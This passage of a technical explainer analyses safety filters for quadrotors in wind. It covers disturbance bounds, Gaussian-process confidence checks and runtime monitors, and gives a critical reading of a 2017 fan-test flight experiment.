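But a crosswind can weaken this cushion. Yang and colleagues note that when a vehicle flies forward fast, some of the air near the ground escapes, which reduces the extra lift. Wind blowing past a hovering vehicle should have a similar effect. When a vehicle tilts near the ground, its lower rotors gain more lift, which creates a torque that levels it. Yang and colleagues measured this torque and found that it was greatest at a height of about 18 cm. At that height, a vehicle leaning against the wind needs extra motor effort to hold its tilt.

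Wind can therefore change d in either direction. Tilting and balancing at full thrust always reduce lift, while the air around the rotors may add to the loss or partly cancel it.

### Why the altitude model cannot represent the cause

The filter looks up the value of a state from its altitude and vertical speed. At 0.5 m and 2 m/s downwards, it returns V = 0 both for a level vehicle in still air, which can stop, and for a vehicle leaning at 30° in a strong wind, which may not. No single correction to that value can be right for both vehicles.

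A model that contains the cause needs at least the tilt angle. Böhm and colleagues use one for motion in a single vertical plane. With gravity and a wind force added, and with T for total thrust divided by mass, its equations for straight-line motion are:

vertical acceleration = T·cos θ − 9.8

sideways acceleration = wind push − T·sin θ

A third equation gives the rotation from the wind's torque and the difference between the rotor thrusts. The state now has six numbers: height, sideways position, tilt and the rate at which each of them changes. V can usually be calculated on a grid for at most five. Leaving out sideways position leaves five, but the model could then not be used to keep the vehicle away from a wall.

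Rahmadiansah (2026), in *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits*, makes the opposite simplification by guarding only horizontal motion and assuming that another controller holds altitude. His filter has a constant limit on horizontal acceleration, although a real vehicle that needs more thrust for lift may have less left for moving sideways. Fisac and colleagues make the corresponding assumption for vertical motion. Each simplification is reasonable in calm air, when the motors have thrust to spare, but in strong wind both motions must share the same limited thrust.

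### A broken bound without a crash

Now suppose the fan stands on the floor and its wind is strong only below 0.2 m. The vehicle again reaches 0.5 m at 2 m/s, and the filter commands full thrust. The air above 0.2 m is still, so the vehicle slows at the full 6 m/s² and enters the wind at only 0.63 m/s. The disturbance there is 3 m/s², which exceeds the bound, but the vehicle needs less than 7 cm to stop and comes to rest about 13 cm above the floor.

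The same wind at the floor causes a collision if the disturbance higher up is different. If the air above 0.2 m accelerates the vehicle downward at 2 m/s², which the designers allowed for, the vehicle enters the strong wind at 1.26 m/s. It then needs 27 cm to stop and has only 20 cm.

The difference comes from the distance over which each push acts. Full thrust has to reduce v² from 4 to zero within half a metre despite the disturbance. It can do this if the disturbance, averaged over that distance, is at most 2 m/s². With 0.3 m of still air above 0.2 m of wind, the average is 1.2 m/s², so the vehicle stops before it reaches the floor. The proof does not allow this averaging, so a push that is too strong over a few centimetres can remove the guarantee.

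A broken assumption therefore removes the guarantee but does not by itself cause harm. The vehicle in the milder air stayed safe because of conditions that were not guaranteed. An engineer who examined only that flight might conclude that a bound of 2 m/s² was adequate.

### What a larger bound costs

If the designers had assumed a larger disturbance of 3 m/s², the filter would have acted at 0.67 m and prevented the collision. But assuming a larger disturbance also means the vehicle must descend more slowly near the floor. The last column of the table gives the fastest descent from which the vehicle can still stop when it is 0.5 m above the floor.

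| Assumed downward disturbance (m/s²) | Room needed to stop from 2 m/s (m) | Fastest safe descent at 0.5 m (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 1.0 |
| 6 | No distance is enough | 0 |

The usable height shrinks slowly at first. An increase from 2 to 3 m/s² removes 17 cm, which seems a small loss for avoiding the collision. An increase from 4 to 5 m/s² removes another metre. At 5 m/s², the vehicle may descend at 2 m/s only in the top 0.8 m of a 2.8 m room, and part of that is unavailable because a climbing vehicle also needs room to stop below the ceiling. At 6 m/s², no descent speed is safe.

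Designers could use the tilt calculation to choose the bound. Suppose they keep 2 m/s² for ordinary errors and add the 2.4 m/s² that the vehicle loses at a tilt of 20° with a tenth of its thrust used for balance. The new bound is 4.4 m/s², and the vehicle needs about 1.3 m to stop, nearly half the height of the room. The designers would also have to prevent the vehicle from tilting beyond 20°. In a stronger wind it would drift sideways and might hit a wall instead of the floor.

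The filter would apply this bound on calm days too. A quadrotor that inspects objects near the ground would always have to descend slowly because of a wind it might never encounter. The same bound might slow a delivery drone very little, since it spends most of its time high above the ground.

Planners of drone traffic face a similar choice outdoors when they set the buffer of airspace around a drone's planned route. A prototype traffic system had given every flight a buffer of 30 m horizontally and vertically. In *Feasibility of Varying Geo-Fence around an Unmanned Aircraft Operation*, D'Souza, Ishihara and colleagues used each vehicle's top speed and the strongest winds in weather data for two test sites to calculate that about 15 m horizontally and 5 m vertically would usually be enough. Smaller buffers let more drones share the same airspace.

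The smaller buffers depend on more assumptions. D'Souza and colleagues assumed that every vehicle recovers within one second of detecting a disturbance, because they did not have the actual recovery times. Their method also attributes every change in altitude to vertical wind, so it leaves out the lift a vehicle loses when it tilts against a horizontal wind. Even by this method's estimate, the fastest vehicle needed about 9 m vertically at one site. The fixed 30 m buffer wastes space in most conditions but leaves more room for such errors.

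### When no controller can help

The bound can only be raised so far. With a downward disturbance of 6 m/s², full thrust only cancels the push, so a vehicle already descending continues at the same speed until it hits the floor. With 7 m/s², the vehicle sinks even if it starts from a hover. Starting just under the ceiling, it would reach the floor in 2.4 seconds, even at full thrust throughout.

*Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (Li, Verma and colleagues, 2026) defines the backward reachable tube as the states from which a disturbance can force the system into the unsafe set whatever the controller does. At 7 m/s², this tube fills the whole room, so the safe set is empty. Better software cannot change this, because the motors are already producing all the lift they can.

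Tilt alone could create this situation. At 52°, the full thrust of 15.8 m/s² provides only 9.8 m/s² of lift, just enough to carry the vehicle's weight. A vehicle that has to keep a steeper tilt will sink. It might escape by letting the wind carry it sideways out of the airstream, but a filter based on the altitude model cannot plan that escape because the model contains no sideways motion.

Rahmadiansah shows the same limit for horizontal flight. He simulated a quadrotor whose planned path led through three obstacles, using a safety filter based on a control barrier function to avoid them. When acceleration was limited to 0.5 m/s² in each direction, the filter failed at 352 recorded moments to find a command that satisfied all its conditions, and the quadrotor flew through an obstacle. Raising the limit to 0.75 m/s² prevented this. The unsafe flight followed the planned path more closely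 than the safe ones, so an engineer comparing the flights by tracking accuracy would have preferred the unsafe one. The safety proof does not cover this failure because it applies only if the filter can always find a suitable command.

Rahmadiansah suggests more available acceleration, lower speed or earlier intervention as remedies. A quadrotor cannot get stronger motors in flight, but it can slow down or brake sooner. In the worked example, that would prevent the collision only if the quadrotor, descending at 2 m/s, detected the stronger disturbance before dropping below 0.67 m.

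## How the vehicle can check its model during flight

Fisac and colleagues designed their filter to detect when the real disturbance may exceed its bound. During the flight, a computer compares the measured acceleration with the model's prediction and estimates the probability that the disturbance is still within its bound. When that probability falls too low, the filter gives the safe command, even if the vehicle is well inside the safe set.

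### Estimating the disturbance

The vehicle has no sensor for the disturbance, so the computer has to work it out from the motion. Rearranging the altitude model gives:

estimated disturbance = measured vertical acceleration − (k_T·u + k_0 − 9.8)

This difference between measurement and prediction is called a residual. The measured acceleration is itself an estimate, which the computer can get by comparing successive velocity readings, but this method magnifies small errors. At 30 readings per second, a random error of 2 cm/s in each velocity reading becomes an error of about 0.85 m/s² in the acceleration.

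A residual describes the disturbance at one state, but the safe set depends on a bound at every state. Fisac and colleagues fill the gaps with a Gaussian process, a statistical model of an unknown function. It gives the function's value at each state a bell-shaped probability distribution, and it assumes that nearby states have similar values. A covariance formula sets how similar they are. For two altitudes a and b at the same speed, it is:

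covariance = σ_f² · exp( −(a − b)² / (2ℓ²) )

Here σ_f is the typical size of the disturbance, and the length ℓ controls how quickly the disturbance can change with height. If ℓ is 0.3 m, the disturbances at two altitudes 0.3 m apart have a correlation of 0.61, and at 0.9 m apart, 0.01. A separate parameter controls how quickly the disturbance can change with speed. The researchers chose these settings, and the assumed amount of measurement noise, to make the data they had already collected as probable as possible.

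For each state, the Gaussian process gives a mean and a standard deviation σ for the disturbance. The mean follows the residuals and σ is small near many measurements, while far from any measurement the mean returns to the starting guess of zero and σ is large. The disturbance bound is the interval from 1.96σ below the mean to 1.96σ above it, which contains 95% of the bell curve. If the mean is −0.3 m/s² and σ is 0.4 m/s², for example, the bound runs from −1.08 to +0.48 m/s². The computer calculates this interval at every point of the grid and then solves the game from the second section again to get a new safe set.

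According to Fisac and colleagues, this recalculation typically takes seconds or minutes. Even for the altitude model, it took about two seconds. A vehicle descending at 2 m/s would cover 4 m in that time, more than the height of the room. The filter therefore needs a faster check between recalculations.

### The local confidence

Each new residual changes the estimated disturbance at the current state, but the filter is still using the old bound. Let that bound run from d₋ to d₊, and let m and s be the new mean and standard deviation. The probability that the disturbance lies within the bound is:

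λ(x) = ½ · [ erf( (d₊ − m) / (s√2) ) − erf( (d₋ − m) / (s√2) ) ]

The error function, erf, gives areas under a bell curve, so λ(x) is the share of the area under the new curve that lies between the two ends of the old bound. Fisac and colleagues call λ(x) the local safety confidence.

Suppose the bound is ±2 m/s² and the standard deviation is 1.02 m/s². If the mean is 0, the confidence is 0.95, because 2 is 1.96 times 1.02. If new residuals move the mean to 1.5 or −1.5 m/s², the confidence drops to about 0.69. If the mean is 2.5 m/s², which is outside the bound, the confidence is about 0.31.

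The learning controller keeps control only while V(x) is positive and λ(x) is above a threshold λ₀. Otherwise, the filter gives the safe command. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter in this example intervenes when the estimated disturbance reaches the edge of the bound. With 0.8, it intervenes at about 1.1 m/s². With 0.9, it intervenes at about 0.7 m/s², a disturbance that an ordinary draught or a weak battery might cause. A high threshold gives earlier protection but causes more needless interventions.

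Other interventions are needless because an unexpected upward push of 2.5 m/s² lowers the confidence as much as a downward one, even though an upward push helps the vehicle when it is near the floor.

An earlier version of the check, by Akametalu and colleagues, scored the latest residual by its distance from the nearest edge of the bound instead of using probability. The score was 1 at the centre of the bound, 0 at the edge and negative outside. Under a bound of ±2 m/s², a residual of −1.5 scores 0.25 and one of −2.5 scores −0.25. In their flights, when the score fell to 0.1, the filter moved its boundary inwards to the contour of V that the vehicle was on, and kept it there until the computer had produced a new model. The 2017 filter returns control to the learning controller as soon as confidence recovers. But confidence stays low in the place where the vehicle met the disturbance, because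 the Gaussian process keeps the residuals from there.

### One state or a whole contour

The local confidence λ(x) guarantees only that, if the filter gives the safe command at state x, V will hold steady or rise at that moment with a probability of at least λ(x). The guarantee may not last long. Fisac and colleagues derive the minimum time that a currently correct bound will stay correct, given limits on how fast the disturbance and the state can change. Suppose the disturbance is within a constant bound by a margin of 0.5 m/s², changes by at most 5 m/s² per metre of altitude, and does not depend on speed. A vehicle climbing or descending at 2 m/s can then be sure of the bound for only 0.05 seconds.

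A stronger check uses the second section's result that the vehicle is safe if the bound is correct along one whole contour of V between the edge of the safe set and the vehicle's current state. The global safety confidence is the probability that such a contour exists. If the filter takes over when this probability falls to 0.9, for example, the vehicle will stay safe forever with a probability of at least 0.9, provided that the Gaussian process describes the disturbance correctly.

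This probability is much harder to compute because a contour contains infinitely many states, and the bound has to be correct at all of them together. A 95% interval at each state gives less than 95% confidence in the whole contour. If the disturbances at 25 states were independent, the chance that all 25 intervals were correct would be 28%. The real figure is higher because the Gaussian process makes neighbouring values similar. Computing it requires evaluating a joint probability distribution with 25 variables, and Fisac and colleagues report that about 25 was the most that numerical methods could handle efficiently.

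Those 25 states would have to cover every contour under consideration, for example five contours with five states each. Fisac and colleagues therefore suggest calculating a separate probability for each contour, with about 25 states on each, and using the highest. This is cautious, because the chance that at least one contour is correct cannot be lower than the chance for the best one. But checking only 25 states on a contour can make its probability too high, since the bound may fail between them. In the altitude model, a contour is only a curve, which 25 points may describe well, but in the full twelve-variable model of a quadrotor it would be an eleven-dimensional surface, which 25 points could hardly cover.

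Even the simplified version was too slow for some robots' onboard processors, so the researchers flew with the local check. They call it a useful heuristic because it can keep a vehicle out of places where the model is failing, but it doesn't prove that the rest of the flight will be safe. If a correct contour exists below the vehicle, the safe command will keep the vehicle above it, even if the computer hasn't identified it.

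### The time available for detection

In the preceding section's example, the designers allow for a downward disturbance of 2 m/s², but the true disturbance is 3 m/s². Suppose the vehicle is at 1 m and the learning controller is holding a steady descent of 2 m/s. The vehicle needs 0.67 m to stop at full thrust, so full thrust must begin within the next 0.33 m, or about 0.17 seconds. The ordinary filter would apply it only after 0.25 seconds, at a height of 0.5 m, so the check has to bring it forward by at least 0.08 seconds.

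Akametalu and colleagues controlled their vehicle's altitude 30 times a second, which would allow five readings in 0.17 seconds. Whether five are enough depends on the noise. Suppose the estimate starts at a mean of 0 with a standard deviation of 1.02 m/s², every residual is −3 m/s², and the readings are close enough together to count as one state. If the Gaussian process assumes a typical measurement error of 1 m/s², the first reading moves the mean to −1.5 m/s² and the second to just beyond −2 m/s². Confidence drops to 0.68 and then to 0.49, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 takes over after two readings. With a typical error of 3 m/s², each reading changes the estimate much less, so the filter needs 18 readings, or 0.6 seconds, by which time the vehicle has hit the floor.

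Old data can also slow detection. Suppose the vehicle had already taken 20 readings of zero at the same state in still air, with a typical error of 1 m/s², and the filter kept its bound of ±2 m/s². The vehicle would then need 42 new readings, or 1.4 seconds, to outweigh the old ones. If the computer had recalculated the bound from the calm readings, the bound would be only about ±0.4 m/s², and four new readings would be enough. Giving recent measurements more weight would also speed up detection.

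The motors also add a delay. In Akametalu and colleagues' flights, the rotors took 0.15 seconds to cover about 63% of the difference between their current speed and the commanded speed. If thrust lags the same way, the vehicle in the example needs about 0.93 m to stop instead of 0.67 m. That leaves 0.03 seconds for detection, enough for one reading at 30 readings per second. Akametalu and colleagues included this lag in their model, so their safe set allowed for it, but the simpler altitude model of 2017 omits it.

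Other methods of estimating a disturbance face the same limit. *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (2026) uses a disturbance observer, a calculation that continually corrects its estimate from the aircraft's measured motion. The estimate's error provably shrinks exponentially until it is no larger than the disturbance's fastest rate of change divided by the observer's gain. With a gain of 10 per second, this bound on the error is 0.5 m/s² for a disturbance that changes by at most 5 m/s² every second. If a fan raises the disturbance from zero to 3 m/s² in a tenth of a second, the bound rises to 3 m/s², as large as the disturbance itself. A higher gain would lower the bound but make the estimate more sensitive to measurement noise.

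### What can mislead the check

A vehicle can measure the disturbance only where it flies. With a length ℓ of 0.3 m, readings at 1 m have almost no effect on the estimate at 0.1 m, so the confidence near the floor stays at its original 0.95 until the vehicle gets there. If the disturbance increases gradually towards the floor, the vehicle gets some warning on the way down. If strong wind begins abruptly at 0.2 m, a vehicle descending at 2 m/s has only a tenth of a second before it reaches the floor. Scarce data can also make the bound too narrow. This happened in one of the 2017 flights, when the computer calculated a bound from only ten seconds of data. The confidence check then kept the vehicle away from the floor until a better bound was ready.

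The Gaussian process is itself a model and can be wrong. It treats the disturbance as a smooth function of the state, with random measurement error on top. Suppose gusts alternately push the vehicle down and up at 4 m/s² while it hovers at one height. The average residual is zero, so the estimated disturbance stays near zero and the confidence stays high, although every gust breaks the bound. The estimate's standard deviation does not reveal the problem either, because between recalculations it depends only on where the vehicle took its measurements. A residual of −4 m/s² reduces it exactly as much as a residual of zero. The older check uses only the latest residual, so it would react to the first gust, but also to a single bad reading.

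In the preceding section, the vehicle hovering at a tilt of 30° in a sideways wind broke the bound only once the filter commanded full thrust. While it hovered, the residuals settled around −1.5 m/s² and the confidence was about 0.69, so a threshold of 0.5 would have given no warning before the bound was broken.

The computer also derived the safe command from the model that is now in doubt. Near the floor this matters little, because full thrust is the best command for almost any downward disturbance. It matters more when the model is wrong about which states are safe. In the altitude model, the safest states are near the middle of the room, so a vehicle near the floor climbs when its model comes into doubt. Climbing is a good response to a fan on the floor, but it would take the vehicle into stronger wind if the wind came from a vent in the ceiling. When Akametalu and colleagues tested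 a model that was wrong everywhere, the filter kept moving its boundary inwards until the vehicle reached the state with the highest calculated safety. They describe this as the system's best effort, since the conditions for their safety proof no longer held. Filters that re-estimate the wind, such as *LBA-CBF* (2026), correct the model instead of using the old one to choose where to retreat.

### Monitors with a proved limit on false alarms

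Some safety systems have a proof and constantly monitor the vehicle but do not check the model. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system on a modified F-16 fighter jet. Its computer uses a model of the aircraft to predict whether a backup manoeuvre would still succeed from the current state, and it blends that manoeuvre into the pilot's commands as the margin shrinks. In fourteen test scenarios over five flights, the aircraft stayed within its limits even when the pilot deliberately tried to exceed them. However, the system measures how close the aircraft is to a boundary calculated from the model. If the model were wrong, the boundary would be in the wrong place, and the measurement would not reveal the error.

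Two papers from October 2026 test the model and prove a limit on how often false alarms can occur. Such a limit is hard to prove because a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time it runs, repeated 30 times a second, would soon raise one even if the model were perfect.

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers systems with random disturbances. Its barrier certificate is a function B that must never be negative, must be at least 1 at every unsafe state, and must not increase on average from one step to the next. If these conditions hold, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the value of B at the start. The monitor tests the third condition. It keeps a score that starts at 1, and after each step it multiplies the score by 1 plus a chosen weight times the increase in B. It raises an alarm if the score reaches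 20. If the certificate is valid, the score has no tendency to grow, and the chance of an alarm during a run is at most 5%.

The proof limits false alarms but does not guarantee that a true alarm will come in time. If each step multiplies the score by 1.2, the monitor needs 17 steps to reach 20, which takes almost 0.6 seconds at 30 steps a second. The score would have to grow by more than 80% per step to reach 20 within the quadrotor's limit of five steps. Cao and colleagues can lower the alarm level early in a run to gain time, but this gives a higher limit on false alarms, which they also calculate. They say that an alarm is evidence against the certificate and does not predict that the system is about to become unsafe.

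The monitor in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) is closer to a test of the disturbance bound, because it raises an alarm only when the real system falls outside a whole range of models. Any single model learned from data is almost certainly a little wrong, so an alarm about it would mean little. In the paper's example, an agent moves along a line of cells. In the model, each intended move succeeds with a probability between 0.65 and 0.85, but a wind raises the true probability to 0.95 for moves to the right and lowers it to 0.55 for moves to the left. The monitor can multiply its score by 1.1 whenever a move to the right succeeds and by 0.4 whenever it fails. The score cannot grow on average under any model in the range, but it does under the real wind. With these multipliers, the score would typically take nearly 70 moves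 to the right to reach 20.

Kurečka and colleagues found multipliers that adapt to the data, and proved that over long runs their monitor collects evidence at least as fast as it would with any fixed multipliers from the same family. In tests on 23 simulated environments, it generally detected errors sooner than earlier monitors. But the proof covers long runs, so it does not guarantee detection within five readings. The theory also requires a finite list of possible observations, so using it on a quadrotor would first require dividing altitude and speed into cells.

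### Monitors of declared operating conditions

All these checks test for the effect of a changed condition on the vehicle's motion. A monitor can instead measure the conditions directly and compare them with the operational design domain, the declared list of conditions under which the system is supposed to work.

In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) flew such a monitor on a six-rotor drone. The drone used a camera and a neural network to detect people, represented by mannequins, on a landing site for air taxis. The declared conditions were an altitude of 20 to 50 m, a speed of up to 10 m/s, a camera angle within 10° of vertical and a position inside marked areas. Over all twelve flights, 74% of the network's detections were correct, and it detected 51% of the mannequins. For pictures taken within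 the declared conditions, these figures were 96% and 87%.

The declared conditions therefore separated good performance from bad quite well, although the network still missed about one mannequin in eight within them. For the quadrotor, the equivalent would be a limit on wind speed. A wind sensor could give a warning before the vehicle descended, without waiting for residuals to build up, which would ease the problem of the 0.17 seconds. But the sensor would have to be in the airstream, and someone would have to anticipate wind. Torens and colleagues specified good weather for their flights, but their monitor did not measure wind. They had also not yet connected the monitor to the autopilot, so the experiment did not test whether a warning would come early enough for the aircraft to act.

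Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, replace the yes-or-no answer with a score. Their example is a self-parking car that relies on a neural network to detect pedestrians. They start from a hazard, such as hitting a hidden pedestrian, and trace the events that could lead to it back to measurable conditions such as fog, rain, lighting and speed. A Bayesian network, a diagram that links causes to effects with probabilities, then combines the current measurements with evidence about the neural network's reliability to estimate how likely the detector is to work correctly and how uncertain that estimate is.

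Tracing hazards in this way might lead a quadrotor's designers to include wind, if they recognised that a sideways push can reduce lift. Checking residuals does not require them to know this, because a loss of lift shows up in the vertical acceleration whatever its cause.

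## The 2017 flight test with and without the model check

Fisac and colleagues tested the confidence check in the airflow from a fan, which their model did not include. They flew a Hummingbird, a quadrotor lighter and more agile than the Pelican they used for their other flights, but easier for wind to disturb. Motion-capture cameras supplied the Hummingbird's altitude and speed.

### How the researchers set up the test

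The learning controller had to follow a slow path that rose and fell like a sine wave. The researchers hand-picked starting values for its gains, which set how strongly it responds to errors in altitude and speed, and the controller kept adjusting them in flight. The disturbance bound was ±2 m/s² at every altitude and speed. The researchers switched off the recalculation of the safe set, so the bound and the safe set stayed the same throughout. The filter could therefore make the quadrotor retreat from the wind, but without a way to revise its model so that the quadrotor could fly safely there.

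After about 45 seconds, the researchers turned on a fan. It stood on the floor, pointing sideways and slightly upwards at the quadrotor, so its effect grew as the quadrotor came closer to the ground. They flew the test with and without the check. The altitude plots in Akametalu's thesis cover 120 seconds for each version, about 75 of them after the fan started.

The researchers simplified the check to save programming effort. Each new measurement should move the estimated disturbance and also reduce its standard deviation, but they left the standard deviation at its older, larger value. They describe this as conservative, which is true while the estimate is inside the bound, because a wider bell curve puts more probability outside it. The effect reverses once the estimate is outside the bound. With an estimate of −2.5 m/s², for example, reducing the standard deviation from 1.02 to 0.5 m/s²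 lowers the confidence from 0.31 to 0.16. Both values are below one half, so the simplification could delay an intervention only if the threshold were also below one half. The researchers don't give the threshold in their description of the flight.

### What happened after the fan started

Without the check, the quadrotor followed its path down into the airflow and struck the ground repeatedly, and it hit the ground again when the path led down a second time. With the check, the computer quickly detected a mismatch with the model near the floor. The filter then overrode the learning controller, and the quadrotor stayed out of the affected region for the rest of the flight, even when the path led back into the airflow.

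The vehicle followed a slow path but still could not stop in time. A slow vehicle needs little room to stop, so the ordinary filter lets it come very close to the floor. Suppose the path rises and falls by 0.5 m around its centre every 20 seconds. The vehicle then never needs to descend faster than about 0.16 m/s. For the illustrative vehicle from the worked calculation, which the designers expect to slow by at least 4 m/s every second, the filter would take over only 3 mm above the floor, where the fan's effect is strongest.

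The vehicle may also be moving much faster than its path requires by the time the filter acts. Suppose the same vehicle is hovering at 0.3 m when the air starts to accelerate it downward at 3 m/s², and the learning controller does not react. When the filter takes over at 0.13 m, the vehicle is falling at 1 m/s, and it hits the floor at 0.5 m/s. A real learning controller would probably add some thrust during the fall, which would soften the impact or prevent it.

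### Why the retreat could work

The filter with the check could apply the same full thrust much higher up. Suppose the fan's downward push is zero at a height of 1 m and increases steadily to 4 m/s² at the floor. The bound of 2 m/s² then fails below 0.5 m. If the confidence threshold is 0.8 and the estimate matches the true disturbance as it changes, the filter intervenes when the push reaches about 1.1 m/s², at a height of 0.72 m, where the bound is still correct.

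The bound is also correct everywhere along the contour V = 0.6 m, so the theorem about the contours of V applies. The slowly descending vehicle is above this contour when the filter intervenes, and the safe command can keep it there. If the learning controller regains control and follows the path down again, the confidence falls and the filter intervenes again. Akametalu and colleagues claimed in a 2014 paper that such a strategy could preserve safety "under weaker conditions than current safety approaches".

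The ordinary filter does not intervene until the vehicle reaches the contour V = 0. For a slow vehicle, this contour lies just above the floor, where the bound is wrong in the example.

This explanation fits the flight, but the flight did not test it directly. The computer checked only the vehicle's current state, while a contour also includes states that the vehicle did not visit, such as fast descents from greater heights. To confirm the explanation, the researchers would have had to measure the disturbance at enough of these states. The vehicle may have escaped simply because its motors were stronger than the wind at the height where the filter took over.

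### Two flights without a fan

In two companion flights, the researchers used the Pelican and the same safety method, but no fan. Both flights started with a disturbance bound of ±1.5 m/s² and used a path that switched abruptly between 1.5 m and 0.1 m.

In the first flight, all the learning controller's gains started at zero. The researchers switched off both the model check and the recalculation of the safe set, so the ordinary filter alone kept the quadrotor from crashing. Once the controller had learned to follow the path roughly, the filter intervened only during the steep descents.

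The filter also slowed the learning. The algorithm improves its gains by observing the results of its own commands, but while the filter was repeatedly keeping the vehicle off the floor, the measurements mostly reflected the filter's commands.

In the second flight, the check and the recalculation were both on, and the learning controller started with gains the researchers had tuned by hand. After collecting data for 10 seconds, the computer calculated a new disturbance bound and safe set, and the filter began using them at about 12 seconds. The new bound was too narrow, so the safe set was too large.

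A Gaussian process should be uncertain where it has little data, yet ten seconds of data produced a narrow bound. This is probably because the computer also estimated the typical size of the disturbance, σ_f, from those ten seconds. If the estimate is 0.4 m/s², the 95% bound is only about ±0.8 m/s², roughly half the width of the original bound, even at altitudes the vehicle has never visited.

Soon after the change, the measured disturbances repeatedly came close to the new bound. The filter intervened several times and kept the quadrotor away from the floor. The computer then calculated another bound from the first 20 seconds of data. The resulting safe set was larger than the cautious original but smaller than the faulty second one. The quadrotor resumed its path, and low confidence caused no further interventions. In slides about the project, *Safe Learning in Unmanned and Autonomous Systems*,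 Tomlin (2017) labels the three stages "initial", "inaccurate" and "improved".

The error in this flight came from too little data, and collecting more corrected it. In the fan test, the bound was apparently adequate until the air changed. With recalculation switched off, the check could only keep the vehicle away from the wind.

### Which assumptions the fan broke

The clearest explanation Fisac and colleagues give is that the fan violated the assumption that sideways and vertical motion are separate. This is plausible, and they ran the test, but they do not report the tilt angles or motor commands that would confirm it.

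The collisions are the best evidence that the disturbance exceeded ±2 m/s². If the theorem's other premises were true, the vehicle could not have hit the floor while the disturbance stayed within that bound. One of those premises is that the motors deliver full thrust instantly, which real motors cannot do. On a slow path in calm air, the Hummingbird probably never reached the edge of the safe set, so the first 45 seconds of the flight did not show whether the filter could stop it. The flight with zero gains suggests it could, because the same type of filter stopped a quadrotor in free fall. But that was a different quadrotor, so slow motors may still have contributed to the collisions.

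The successful retreat shows that the measurements had moved away from the model's predictions. It is weaker evidence that the disturbance exceeded the 2 m/s² bound, because the check can intervene while the estimated disturbance is still within that bound, as in the example above.

An error in the height of the floor could also cause collisions. In an earlier flight that Akametalu describes, the tracked point on the vehicle was 0.2 m above the floor when the vehicle's base touched it, so the lower limit of the constraint set was 0.2 m. In the fan test the limit was 0 m. If the cameras had tracked a point that high in the fan test, the vehicle would have hit the floor while the filter still calculated a margin of up to 0.2 m. This is unlikely, because the companion flights also used a limit of 0 m and their path went down to 0.1 m. The researchers must have measured altitude differently in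 those flights, and probably did so in the fan test too.

Because of how the test was designed, the fan was also certain to break the assumption that the disturbance depends only on the state. That alone cannot explain the collisions, because the game described by Bansal and colleagues allows the disturbance to jump suddenly within the bound. The worst-case guarantee would still hold if the fan changed the disturbance from 0 to −1.5 m/s².

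However, such a change undermines the local guarantee, which assumes that the disturbance changes gradually as the vehicle moves. When someone turns on a fan, the disturbance can go outside the bound even if the vehicle is hovering in one place.

A change over time could also have made the recalculated bound wrong if the researchers had left the recalculation on. Suppose the computer has 20 readings of 0 from calm air and 20 readings of −3 m/s² from the wind, all at the same state. The recalculation assumes a single true disturbance at that state, so it treats the differences between the readings as measurement noise. If the computer estimates this noise at 1.5 m/s² and starts with the ±2 m/s² bound, its new 95% bound runs from about −1.9 to −1.0 m/s². The true disturbance is outside this range both with the fan on (−3 m/s²) and with it off (0). Because the recalculation was off, the fan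 test could not show how it would respond to a sudden change.

The claim that the disturbance depended on the command is inferred entirely from the way tilting reduces lift. The researchers could have tested it by comparing measurements at the same altitude and speed but different thrusts. An average disturbance of, say, −1.5 m/s² in a hover and −2.5 m/s² at full thrust would show that the disturbance depended on the command and that the bound failed only when the filter intervened.

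### How much the test can show

Fisac and colleagues call the result strong evidence that the local check is an effective best-effort approach to safety in more general conditions. The test shows that the check can protect a real vehicle from a change its model did not include, but it is much weaker evidence about how often the check would succeed or how it would perform in other kinds of wind.

The researchers published the paths of individual flights but no failure rates. Even if the two descents into the wind that used the check were independent trials, two successes would be weak evidence of reliability. A check that failed half the time would still succeed in both descents with a probability of one in four. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%, the researchers would need 59 independent trials without a failure.

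The learning controller also kept changing its gains in both versions of the test, so the quadrotor may have received different commands in each when it reached the wind. This probably does not explain why it collided repeatedly in one version and never in the other. The earlier pair of flights, in which the bound was too narrow from the start, showed a similar pattern, but the same research group ran that experiment and used an older version of the check.

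The size of the disturbance is a more serious gap. The abstract of the 2019 journal version describes it as "strong", and Akametalu's thesis repeats the account of the experiment without giving a wind speed, number of repetitions or measured disturbance. If the downward push was 2.5 m/s², a fixed bound of ±3 m/s² might have prevented the collisions without any check. If the push was more than the motors could overcome, no fixed bound would have made flight near the floor safe, and the quadrotor had to retreat early. The researchers did not test a filter with a wider bound, so their result shows that the check was better than doing nothing about the wind, but not that it was better than a more cautious design.

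The test conditions also favoured the check. The fan's effect increased gradually towards the floor, so the vehicle could detect it before reaching the strongest wind. At 0.16 m/s, a vehicle takes about 1.3 seconds to descend 20 cm, which allows about 38 measurements at 30 per second. The vehicle descending at 2 m/s in the earlier example had time for only five. The safe command suited this particular fan, because climbing took the vehicle out of the wind.

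The constraint set contained no walls, so the filter could not have prevented a sideways collision. The vehicle stayed safe for the rest of the flight, but the local guarantee did not ensure this.

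## Later laboratory flights and simulations with changing wind

In the 2017 fan test, the filter could only keep the quadrotor out of the wind. In later experiments, the vehicle also had to finish a task, such as flying through a passage, in a wind that its original model left out. Researchers have tried fixed-model filters, which keep one model for the whole flight; worst-case filters, which always guard against a range of models; and adaptive filters, which re-estimate the model during the flight.

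### Flights beside a fan

In *LBA-CBF*, AL-Sunni and colleagues flew a Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadrotor, beside an upright cylinder while a fan blew it towards the cylinder. An ordinary controller computed horizontal accelerations 50 times a second, and the safety filter changed them when necessary to avoid a collision.

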